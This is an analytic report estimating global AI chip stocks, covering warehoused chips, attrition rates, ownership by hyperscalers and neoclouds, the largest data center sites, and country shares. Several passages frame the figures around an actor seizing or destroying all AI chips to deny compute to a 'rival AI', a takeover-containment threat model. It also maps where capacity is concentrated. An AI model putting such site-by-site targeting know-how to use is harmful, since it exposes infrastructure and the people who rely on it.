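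Renting probably explains little of the gap between the documents and Microsoft's own purchases. TechRadar's *Microsoft just got its hands on 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips* describes a deal in which the neocloud Nebius supplies Microsoft with the newest Blackwells. Epoch AI would count those chips as Nebius's, so leaving them out of the documents would not add to the gap.

Sources inside Microsoft told the Guardian that the total number of chips had barely changed in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the company's growth. In the quarter before the report, Microsoft said it had added 31 data centers and another gigawatt of capacity, and revenue from its cloud business, Azure, was 43 percent higher than a year earlier. The number of chips could stay flat while capacity rose if Microsoft was replacing old chips with much faster ones. Or much of the new gigawatt may have gone to ordinary servers,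 as the Bloomberg figure suggests.

### How many chips are in warehouses

Zitron makes a much broader claim, that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by customers who take years to install the chips. The best evidence comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that Microsoft was short of power but no longer short of chips. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes him on a later podcast describing chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

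Zitron's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, published in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At in March 2026, estimates that only 3 gigawatts of computing equipment came online in 2025 and that it took six months to install one quarter's worth of Nvidia's sales. If half of each quarter's chips went into storage, then after a year half of that year's chips, or about 30 percent of the world's stock, would be waiting to be installed.

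The 3-gigawatt estimate is probably too low. CoreWeave's capacity grew from 360 to 850 megawatts in 2025. That growth would be a sixth of all the capacity that came online worldwide, yet CoreWeave owned only about 6 percent of Nvidia's total capacity. On Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip, the 2.5 million Blackwells that Nvidia had sold by October 2025 would need about 5.5 gigawatts. Either Zitron missed a lot of capacity, or close to half of those Blackwells were in storage, even if none of the 3 gigawatts went to that year's Hoppers or Google and Amazon chips. Zitron's earlier article in Where's Your Ed At, *Where Are All The Data Centers?*, emphasizes how few projects seem to be finished. But owners can also put chips into existing buildings, and they don't always announce it.

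Companies also have a financial reason not to store chips for very long. A chip that rents for $3 an hour, roughly the rate Epoch AI assumes for a Blackwell, could bring in about $20,000 a year even if it were idle a fifth of the time. A company that stores 100,000 of them for a year therefore gives up around $2 billion in rent. Nvidia's chips also lose value as better ones arrive.

Strong demand for computing capacity is only limited evidence that the chips already sold are running, because a shortage of electricity would also leave customers waiting while unopened chips pile up. Microsoft said in July 2026 that customers wanted more capacity than it had, and that it was quickly earning money from what it added. According to Zitron, Anthropic was desperate enough to take on xAI's Colossus 1, a site with about 200,000 H100s and H200s that were no longer new. Such demand is still evidence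 against the idea that nobody needs the chips, and it gives their owners a good reason to install them quickly.

Critics of the build-out cite Microsoft most often, and the leaked documents suggest that it had installed most of the chips it bought. Worldwide, between a tenth and a third of capacity had probably not yet been installed in mid-2026. The share would be as high as a third only if other big buyers were about as slow as Microsoft seems to be. The Guardian's findings and Zitron's later article share a source, so they are not independent confirmations.

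Anyone trying to seize or destroy every AI chip would also have to find the ones in storage, because their owners could install them next month. A count of the chips to be removed should therefore include uninstalled chips, along with the finished chips in Nvidia's own inventory, even though it makes sense to subtract uninstalled chips when estimating how much AI the world can run now.

### How long chips last

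Only physical failure or scrapping removes a chip from the stock for good. Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan is between three and six years, but this range includes both chips that break and chips that owners retire to free space and electricity for something better.

*Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) compares AI chips with the specialised machines that mine Bitcoin. An earlier analysis put the economic life of a mining machine at 16 months, because more efficient ones kept arriving, while miners' accounts spread its cost over five years. According to the post, the same problem is developing with AI chips. If so, their owners' profits are overstated. But a chip that no longer earns enough to cover its electricity still works, and its owner may sell it, often to a smaller buyer who is harder to trace.

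So far, large owners seem slow to give up their older chips. Microsoft still had many A100s in use in 2026, six years after the chip's release. In its model of CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes that the company retired about half of its small 2022 fleet during 2023 but will retire nothing in 2026, because customers still want older GPUs. If electricity stays scarce, owners may retire old chips sooner to free up power for new ones that do more with it.

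Owners rarely publish how many chips fail, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of those 220 faults had ruined a different chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3 percent of its chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year.

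In a training run of this kind, thousands of chips work in step, so one error can interrupt them all. The chip that caused the error may work again after a restart or a repair, so the rate of permanent loss was probably below 9 percent. However, 54 days is too short to show how chips wear out in their fifth or sixth year.

Chip failures have made little difference to the world total so far, because the stock is young. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, the average unit of capacity is about a year old. An annual loss of 9 percent would therefore have removed about 9 percent of all capacity sold, and an annual loss of 3 percent would have removed about 3 percent. Even if every chip sold before 2024 had stopped working, the stock at the start of December 2026 would be less than 4 percent smaller in H100e. The loss in number of chips would be larger, because older chips are less powerful.

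### If nobody made any more

Attrition matters more if production stops. Suppose an actor shut every chip factory and then simply waited. If a constant fraction f of the chips fails each year, the share left after t years is:

share left = (1 − f)^t

If 9 percent of the chips fail each year, about 62 percent would still work after five years (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62). The last column of the table shows how long it would take for 45 million H100e to fall to 100,000, the larger of the two amounts used earlier as examples of what a rival AI might need.

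| Lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time to fall to 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | about 200 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | about 65 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | about 27 years |

The 200-year figure isn't credible, because failures would presumably become more common as the chips aged, and even the oldest A100s are only six years old. Still, waiting for chips to fail would clearly be a very slow way to deprive anyone of them.

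Spare parts could change these numbers a great deal in either direction. If 9 percent of chips fail each year and none are replaced, only about 2 percent of eight-chip H100 servers would have all their chips working after five years. By moving working chips between servers, an owner could keep roughly 62 percent of the servers full. Stored chips would also help, since they would have much less wear. But power supplies, fans and network cards fail too, and a shortage of any of these would leave working chips without a usable server.

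Cooling also affects how long chips last. Heat ages electronics, so an owner who ran the chips more gently could expect them to last longer, but would get less computation from them each year. The newest racks use liquid cooling, so their owners would also have to maintain the pumps and pipes.

Software support is the least urgent of these problems. If Nvidia stopped issuing updates, an H100 would still run the programs it already runs. Its owner would stop getting security fixes and gradually lose compatibility with new tools, but with a working copy of an AI model and the software around it, they could keep using both until the hardware failed.

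## Who owns the chips and where the large sites are

Five American companies known as hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned about 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Researchers can identify the sites that hold a little under half of the capacity now running. The rest is in places that nobody has publicly counted.

### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its buyers

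Chips that a company designs for its own use are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI assigns every TPU made through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, and it assigns all of Huawei's Ascends to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it sells to almost everyone, often through server makers, and doesn't publish who ends up with them.

For most of 2025, Nvidia reported that "large cloud service providers" as a group accounted for about half of its data-center revenue. The analysts take this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta has no cloud business, so its purchases aren't in that figure. Adding them brings the five hyperscalers' share to between 55 and 60 percent.

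The analysts split that total using estimates from Bloomberg and Omdia. Bloomberg calculated in January 2025 that Microsoft provided 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue, Meta 9.3 percent, Amazon 7.5 percent and Google 5.6 percent. Omdia, which counted Hopper chips instead, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought more than twice as many as any other hyperscaler and Oracle bought 125,000. Bloomberg's percentages are of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming cards, and data centers brought in about 88 percent of that revenue in 2024. Meta's average across the two sources was 9.5 percent of total revenue, so its share of data-center revenue was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11 percent.

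Those estimates were out of date by the end of 2025, when Nvidia was selling nearly three times as much computing capacity a year as in 2024. The analysts therefore checked them against companies' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2025, a smaller fraction of its capital spending would have gone to Nvidia, which would be odd for a company investing heavily in AI, so they raised its share to about 13 percent. Oracle spent roughly half as much as Meta, which alone would suggest a 6 percent share, but they gave it 7 or 8 percent because it leases its buildings and spends nearly everything on equipment. They kept Microsoft at 21 percent and gave Amazon and Google about 9 percent each.

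The last adjustment is for price. Hyperscalers pay about 5 to 10 percent less than smaller buyers, so a given share of revenue buys them a slightly larger share of the chips. If d is the discount and h is the hyperscalers' share of the market, then:

extra chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and d is 10 percent, the result is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. A hyperscaler therefore gets about 6 percent more chips than its spending would buy at the average price.

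A separate calculation based directly on capital spending gave about 18 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Meta, so the shares could easily be off by two or three points. Oracle's share of 7 or 8 percent means that it bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. About 250,000 H100e were running by September at Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where Oracle's chips serve OpenAI. That is about half of Oracle's purchases, a believable portion for its biggest project, so the site gives Oracle's figure some support.

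For smaller owners, the analysts use whatever each company reveals. CoreWeave publishes its electrical capacity, which they convert into a chip count. For xAI, the AI company that SpaceX bought, they add up its data centers. Official Chinese purchases are visible mostly because Nvidia made special models for China and earned nearly all of their revenue there.

### Ownership at the end of 2025

Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of that came from TPUs. Without them, Google would have been roughly level with Oracle. The table gives the latest available figures, with shares of the 20.4 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by then.

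| Owner | Capacity at the end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.1 | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 3% |
| Other | about 3.6 | about 18% |

"Other" is what remains after subtracting the estimates for all the other owners from the total. It covers the chips of smaller clouds, companies and laboratories, but it also includes the errors in those estimates, which are large. The estimate for Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, and the gap between those figures is larger than CoreWeave's whole fleet.

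The Chinese row excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise China's share to between 7 and 13 percent, mostly by moving chips out of the "Other" row. Even at 13 percent, Chinese companies together would have owned less than Microsoft.

Microsoft's figure needs some caution, since the internal documents that the Guardian described came to less than 3 million H100e even in mid-2026.

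A bigger problem is that nobody has yet published ownership estimates that include chips sold since the end of 2025. By early December 2026, those sales exceeded the total for all earlier years, measured in H100e. The hyperscalers' share may have fallen. Nvidia said that the five together made up slightly more than half of its data-center revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that its other customers were growing faster. But even if the five bought only half of everything sold in 2026, they would own about 59 percent of the stock.

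SpaceX has moved up the list of owners. Its two big sites in Memphis, Tennessee, together have nearly 1.8 million H100e, close to 4 percent of the stock. Anthropic may have joined the list. It ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, whose chief executive spoke of supplying one gigawatt of them in 2026. That would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, and Anthropic would own them instead of renting them from Google.

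### Why the hyperscalers' share is sometimes 60 percent

Published figures for the five hyperscalers range from about 60 to 71 percent, and they are easier to reconcile than they look.

One figure for the hyperscalers' share, around 60 percent, covers only Nvidia's chips. That is about 8.2 million of the 13.6 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Google's TPUs add 3.8 million and Amazon's chips 1.1 million. The five companies also bought most of AMD's chips, perhaps another million H100e. That brings their total to about 14 million out of 20.4 million H100e, or 69 percent.

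The other difference comes from a mistake. In a post announcing its ownership data, Epoch AI said that the five hyperscalers controlled about two thirds of the world's capacity, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. A chart from Epoch AI now shows 71 percent, up from 63. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both "Oracle" and "Other", and inflated the world total by about 5 percent. Removing the duplicates raises two thirds to 70 percent and 60 percent to 63, so the correction explains nearly all of the change.

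The launch announcement is dated April 6, nine days before the correction, but it gives the hyperscalers' share as over 70 percent, so someone presumably updated the text later. The figure to use for the end of 2025 is 71 percent.

### Owners and users

OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, yet it probably used more computing capacity than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. These are Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers:

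| Developer | Capacity used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

OpenAI's number is fairly reliable because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. DeepMind's range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves out chips that a parent company rents to others, so a TPU that Anthropic rents from Google counts only for Anthropic.

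Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the time, assuming three months between sale and installation. The five therefore used less than 40 percent of the total. OpenAI alone used about 11 percent, or up to 15 percent if installation took six months.

Many of the other chips ran cloud services and recommendation systems. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which uses some of it to run Google's own Gemini models for paying companies. Meta uses GPUs to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and outside estimates from mid-2025 put this at about half of its AI capacity. Shutting down every leading AI laboratory would therefore have left most of the world's accelerators running, and the companies that held them could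 have put them to other uses.

A single site can also involve several companies. At Stargate Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or partly own the site, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI has no known stake in the site, although the site is widely associated with it. A court order to hand over the chips OpenAI owns would yield very few. A court could obtain the chips in Abilene by ordering Oracle to hand them over, if Oracle obeyed.

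Chips can change users without moving. In 2026, Anthropic rented xAI's Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year in total, more than it spent on computing in all of 2025. SpaceX still owned the chips, but anyone worried about which laboratory might build a dangerous model would now have to count that capacity as Anthropic's.

### What the site database covers

In September 2026, Epoch AI's database *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity. By December 3, it had grown to 99 sites and covered an estimated 46 percent, according to Epoch AI's description of its method. Epoch AI relies mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements. It focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will eventually draw about 100 megawatts or more, but it includes smaller ones outside the United States.

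The percentage covers only chips that are running. Globaia (2026), which republishes the data as an interactive chart, gives the 86 sites a combined 13.9 million H100e in early September. If that was 44 percent of the world total, about 32 million H100e were running. Makers had sold some 37 or 38 million by then, and the difference is consistent with chips taking two or three months to install.

The same assumption gives about 37 million H100e running in early December, of which the 99 sites would hold about 17 million. Their electricity supply implies a similar number. In September the tracked sites had about 1,050 H100e per megawatt of IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment itself. Epoch AI puts the 99 sites at 15.7 gigawatts, which at the same ratio would support 16.5 million H100e.

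Adding thirteen sites raised coverage by only two percentage points because the world total also grew. The tracked sites hold a little over a third of all AI chips ever sold, including those not yet installed.

The 46 percent figure is itself uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The power estimate for any one site is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about four times out of five, and the estimate of the world total has its own errors. The database also partly depends on the estimates of sales and ownership. When the researchers know a building's power but not its chips, they assume it holds whatever its owner was buying around that time. If they have misjudged Microsoft's purchases, they have probably misjudged some of Microsoft's sites too.

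### Colossus 2 and Horinger

The five largest sites by computing capacity are all in the United States. Together they have about 4.85 million H100e, or 13 percent of what is running worldwide.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (megawatts) | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
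| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2, which outside investors partly own, only recently became the largest site by power capacity. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second, with 946 megawatts to New Carlisle's 1,037. Within about a month, its estimated capacity rose by 300 megawatts, more than most AI sites have in total. It should reach about 1,530 megawatts in 2027, but Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is supposed to pass it by 2028 with nearly 2,300.

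A site's power is a poor measure of its computing capacity. New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, has more electricity than Stargate Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon filled it with Trainium chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Abilene's.

Epoch AI has found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 started up in 2024. The world's stock has been doubling in a little under nine months. Colossus 1 began with 100,000 H100e, about 2 percent of all the chips sold by that time, and Colossus 2 now has about 3 percent. Chips are therefore slowly becoming more concentrated at the largest site, though it still holds a small share of the world's stock.

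In early November, Huawei's site in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, had an estimated 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. That share has since fallen to about 5.5 percent, only because Colossus 2 has grown.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces the site's construction from satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, with 19,000 H100e. A second was running by May 2026 and a third by August, bringing the site to 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts. The researchers expect another building to start up around the end of December and the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Their estimates allow for partly empty buildings. For a hall that can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, they count only 76 percent of that number, because that is the reported share of racks in use in the area.

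Horinger also provides less computing per megawatt, about 480 H100e compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. It uses about a seventh as much power as Colossus 2 and provides roughly an eighteenth of the computing.

Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, in northern China, has almost the same power as Horinger but even less computing capacity, at 32,000 H100e. It holds an estimated 213,000 chips, all of them Nvidia H20s, which count for little in H100e. Someone trying to stop large training runs could reasonably leave Zhangbei for later, but removing every accelerator would mean dealing with about as many chips there as at Colossus 1.

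### How many sites hold most of the capacity

A quarter of the world's running capacity, or about 9.3 million H100e, is in somewhere between 11 and 40 sites. The five largest sites have 13 percent, so reaching 25 percent takes another 4.4 million H100e from the other 94 tracked sites. None of those is larger than the fifth, so at least six more are needed. They average about 130,000 H100e, and the largest 35 must average at least that much, so 35 are certainly enough. The total is probably nearer 11, since the third, fourth and fifth sites are almost the same size and the next few are unlikely to be much smaller. The same estimate can't be made for shares above 46 percent, because public data doesn't cover the rest of the world's capacity.

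The number of untracked sites depends on how large they are. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers of every kind at about 140 above 100 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 smaller ones. Most held ordinary servers, and many surely still do. But any of them could house a few racks of accelerators, so the estimate gives a sense of how many small AI sites there might be. Comparing it with the AI database, whose 99 sites average nearly 160 megawatts each, also shows how quickly the largest sites have changed.

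The lower part of the table depends on assumptions about the 20 million H100e outside the tracked sites. It assumes that half of that capacity is in sites with 30,000 to 100,000 H100e, 30 percent in sites with 5,000 to 30,000, and 20 percent in sites with 200 to 5,000. The low count assumes that every site is at the top of its range, and the high count assumes that every site is at the bottom.

| Share of running capacity | Million H100e | Number of sites | Basis |
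|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.85 | 5 | Site data |
| 25% | 9.3 | 11 to 40 | Limits calculated from site data |
| 46% | 17 | 99 | Site data; the data end here |
| 50% | 18.5 | 115 to 150 | Assumed site sizes |
| 75% | 27.8 | 225 to 580 | Assumed site sizes |
| 90% | 33.3 | 460 to 3,100 | Assumed site sizes |
| 99% | 36.6 | 1,100 to 20,000 | Assumed site sizes |

These assumptions are guesses, and the last row is mostly illustrative. Different plausible guesses would change the numbers a lot, but probably not the overall pattern. The first half of the capacity is in roughly a hundred places, most of them enormous and already on a public map. The last tenth could easily be spread across more places than all the rest combined.

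The upper limit is 100,000 H100e because the researchers look for every site above about 100 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly that many. They have surely still missed some large sites, especially in China and among Google's older campuses. If 20 of the missing sites held 300,000 H100e each, the count for 75 percent could fall below 200. The count for 99 percent would barely change, because small sites make up most of it.

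Even an actor that reached 99 percent would leave about 370,000 H100e running, not counting the chips in storage. That is more than three times the 100,000 used earlier as an example of what a rival AI might need.

### Which countries the chips are in

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an April 2025 study of about 500 large groups of AI chips, found about 75 percent of their computing performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. But its dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing performance, and the global stock has grown about fivefold since.

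The underlying records come from Epoch AI's GPU clusters database, which its staff compiled by searching news articles, research papers, press releases and existing lists of supercomputers. This method favors countries whose companies publicly announce their machines. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned analysis of a later version of the database, covers the 482 clusters with a confirmed location and known performance. It places 77.6 percent of their computing power in the United States and 10.8 percent in China. This supports the American figure only a little, because most of the data are the same.

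The newer site database isn't enough to establish the American share either, because its 99 sites account for only 46 percent of running capacity. Most of them are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Even if all of them were, the rest of the American share would still be an inference.

The gap is far wider for China. In September, only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources. Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 113,000 H100e, equivalent to about a tenth of the around 1.1 million that Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025.

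Ownership data cover far more of the chip stock than site data do, but they don't show where the chips are. The table compares the two.

| | Large clusters by location, spring 2025 | All chips by owner's home country, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | at least 78% |
| China | 15% | just over 5%, or 7–13% with smuggled chips |
| Everywhere else, or unknown | 10% | up to 16% |

The Chinese share may have fallen partly because US export controls cut off most official Nvidia sales during 2025, while American companies kept buying. The older dataset's patchy coverage probably explains some of the difference.

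Some companies keep chips outside their home country. CoreWeave, an American company, has about 20,000 Blackwells in southern Norway, possibly for OpenAI. Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam but owns 22,500 of the newest Blackwells in New Jersey, and Microsoft probably uses them. A Norwegian court would have more immediate power over CoreWeave's Norwegian chips than an American court, although the American court could give orders to the company's managers.

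A chip's user may be in a different country from both its owner and the data center. Oracle, an American company, rents AI chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from data centers that are reportedly outside China. Those chips are American in a list of owners and fall under the data center's country in a list of sites, so a government worried about Chinese AI couldn't learn from either list that a Chinese company was using them.

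Nvidia's accounts are even less useful for working out where the chips are. About a fifth of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, many of which assemble servers for other companies. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from those customers was for buyers in the United States and Europe. It also attributes around 15 percent of its data-center revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. Nvidia says the main customers for these projects are based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, so a fair amount of capacity is going to places that barely appear in either set of figures.

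The best single guess is still that about three quarters of AI computing capacity is in the United States. American companies own slightly more than that share but keep some of it abroad, while foreign companies such as Nebius have put some of theirs in the United States. The guess could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. If it is right, about 9 million H100e are running in other countries, roughly as much as chipmakers had sold worldwide in total by March 2025.

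## Chips in universities, small clouds, companies and private hands

CoreWeave and the owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other" held about 4.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 22 percent of the stock. If their share has stayed the same, they had roughly 10 million H100e in early December 2026, including an uncertain number of chips that smugglers took to China. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these owners, so dividing the 10 million among them takes a lot of guesswork.

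### Neoclouds

CoreWeave's active capacity grew from 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 to 1.5 gigawatts by the end of June 2026, according to The Energy Mag, with nearly 500 megawatts added in the second quarter. A B300 needs about 2.26 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and counts as 2.5 H100e, so a megawatt of new capacity supports about 1,100 H100e. The extra 650 megawatts would hold around 700,000 H100e, bringing CoreWeave's running total to about 1.5 million.

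CoreWeave is also easier to follow than most of its competitors, which are private. It is a public company and owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), so it has to tell investors a good deal about its business.

*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a review of GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 124 about a year earlier. The list includes hyperscalers, marketplaces and government-backed projects as well as neoclouds. The reviewers rated 84 of the providers and estimated their coverage at 95 percent of the market by volume.

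That leaves about 125 unrated providers with 5 percent of the market. If GPU clouds of every kind held 10 million H100e at the time, the unrated ones would have averaged about 4,000 each, and most would have had fewer. Some clouds offered nothing newer than the A100 or even the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. By contrast, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a CoreWeave cluster of 42,000 H200s and a fleet of 24,000 Hoppers at Voltage Park, a smaller neocloud.

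The neoclouds' total capacity is hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that owners it doesn't list separately had about a quarter of all Nvidia capacity at the end of 2025, or 3.4 million H100e, and thinks neoclouds may have had most of that, which would be at least 1.7 million H100e on top of CoreWeave's 850,000. But CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If both estimates are right, those 15 had less than 850,000 H100e, and smaller Western companies and clouds in Asia and the Middle East together had a similar amount or more.

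That is possible, because Asia has many cloud companies that Western analysts know little about. Or the 3.4 million may be too high because of errors in the estimates for bigger owners. On these figures, neoclouds had between 2.6 and 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The same share of today's stock would be 6 to 7.5 million, though 5 to 8 million is a safer range.

Many neoclouds don't own the buildings their chips are in. According to *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai, the landlord is often a former Bitcoin miner, such as TeraWulf or Core Scientific, that already had land and a large grid connection. This helps anyone trying to find the chips, because a small cloud company that says little in public may have a publicly traded landlord that announces its leases.

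A couple of hundred companies run neoclouds, some with dozens of sites and some with only a few rented racks, so there are perhaps 300 to 1,000 separate neocloud locations.

### Government-backed projects

Nvidia's "sovereign AI" projects, which brought in about 15 percent of its data-center revenue in 2025, overlap heavily with the neoclouds. Nvidia sold roughly 9 million H100e that year, so the projects would have received about 1.4 million, or more than half a million Blackwells.

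It's hard to find that many chips in public lists of national projects. Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich, the largest running system of standalone B200s or B300s that Air Street Press tracks, has 10,000 chips. SoftBank in Japan and Naver Cloud in South Korea have 4,000 each. Most of the biggest projects were still plans in July 2026, including up to 600,000 chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia and 260,000 for a national program in South Korea.

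Air Street Press' list is far from complete, though. It included about 120,000 Blackwells of all types in operation, less than 5 percent of what Nvidia had probably sold by October 2025, and 461,000 of the 4 million Hoppers that Nvidia said it had shipped. The list is useful for the size of particular clusters, but we can't conclude from it that the sovereign chips are missing. Nvidia also has an obvious reason to apply the flattering label "sovereign AI" broadly, and Epoch AI calls it a marketing term with no clear definition.

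Most of these chips already belong in the neocloud total. Government backing could still make them harder to seize, because a state that has promoted a project as a national asset may resist a foreign demand to shut it down.

### National laboratories and public supercomputers

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which had 27,648 of Nvidia's older V100 chips and belonged to Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the performance in its dataset rose from 40 to 80 percent over those six years, while the public share fell below 20 percent. The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' machines.

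The public share of the world's capacity is much lower than 20 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and it probably overrepresents public machines because governments like to announce them. If the dataset includes nearly all public machines, they had at most 2 to 4 percent of the world's capacity, or about 190,000 to 370,000 H100e based on Epoch AI's figures for March 2025.

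A few big machines make up much of that. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has about 63,700 Intel chips, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips. Together they total roughly 100,000 H100e on paper. Scientists use them largely for simulations that need more precise arithmetic than AI does, but the chips can run AI models too. JUPITER, in Germany, has 23,536 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. Most public machines have hundreds or a few thousand chips.

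The public total is probably between 300,000 and 600,000 H100e now, in perhaps 100 to 300 places. It could rise sharply when Argonne finishes Solstice and Equinox, two systems planned to have a total of 110,000 Blackwells (about 275,000 H100e). The evidence for this group is better than for any other owner of similar size, since laboratories publish exact chip counts and rankings list their machines. Chinese public systems and any used for secret military or intelligence work are exceptions.

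### Universities

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for renting more from a cloud. If the four GPUs were A100s, they would amount to about 1.3 H100e.

The best-equipped universities have far more. The University of Florida installed about 500 Blackwells in its HiPerGator supercomputer in 2025, or about 1,250 H100e. Some campuses house much bigger machines that governments paid for, which belong in the public supercomputer category. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 GH200s, and the University of Texas planned about 4,000 Blackwells for Horizon, a national machine due in 2026. Thousands of people share these machines, so their chip counts aren't directly comparable with one researcher's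 four chips.

National surveys give a better idea of what an ordinary university has. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that universities there had an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users of their research computing systems. Most of the main chips were A100s, often four to a server, and some universities still used V100s. If all 355 were A100s, eight or nine users would share the equivalent of one H100.

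In Germany, 55 of 64 universities have their own computing cluster, but only eight of 38 universities of applied sciences do. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counts 87 academic clusters and sorts them by number of ordinary processor cores, which reflects how most of them were designed to be used. Fourteen are among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and only five of those rely mainly on GPUs. A search of every German campus for AI chips would therefore turn up many clusters with few or none.

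*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing and finds the same uneven pattern, with a small group of papers accounting for much of the reported GPU capacity. Many of the papers come from companies, and many don't list the hardware used, so this is only indirect evidence about universities.

The gap may be widening. Allen and Taufer report that annual research spending at American computing departments near the top of the range rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while it barely changed at those near the bottom. Only part of that money goes to chips. Shared national machines help poorer universities somewhat, but researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the machines' computing time between 2014 and 2023.

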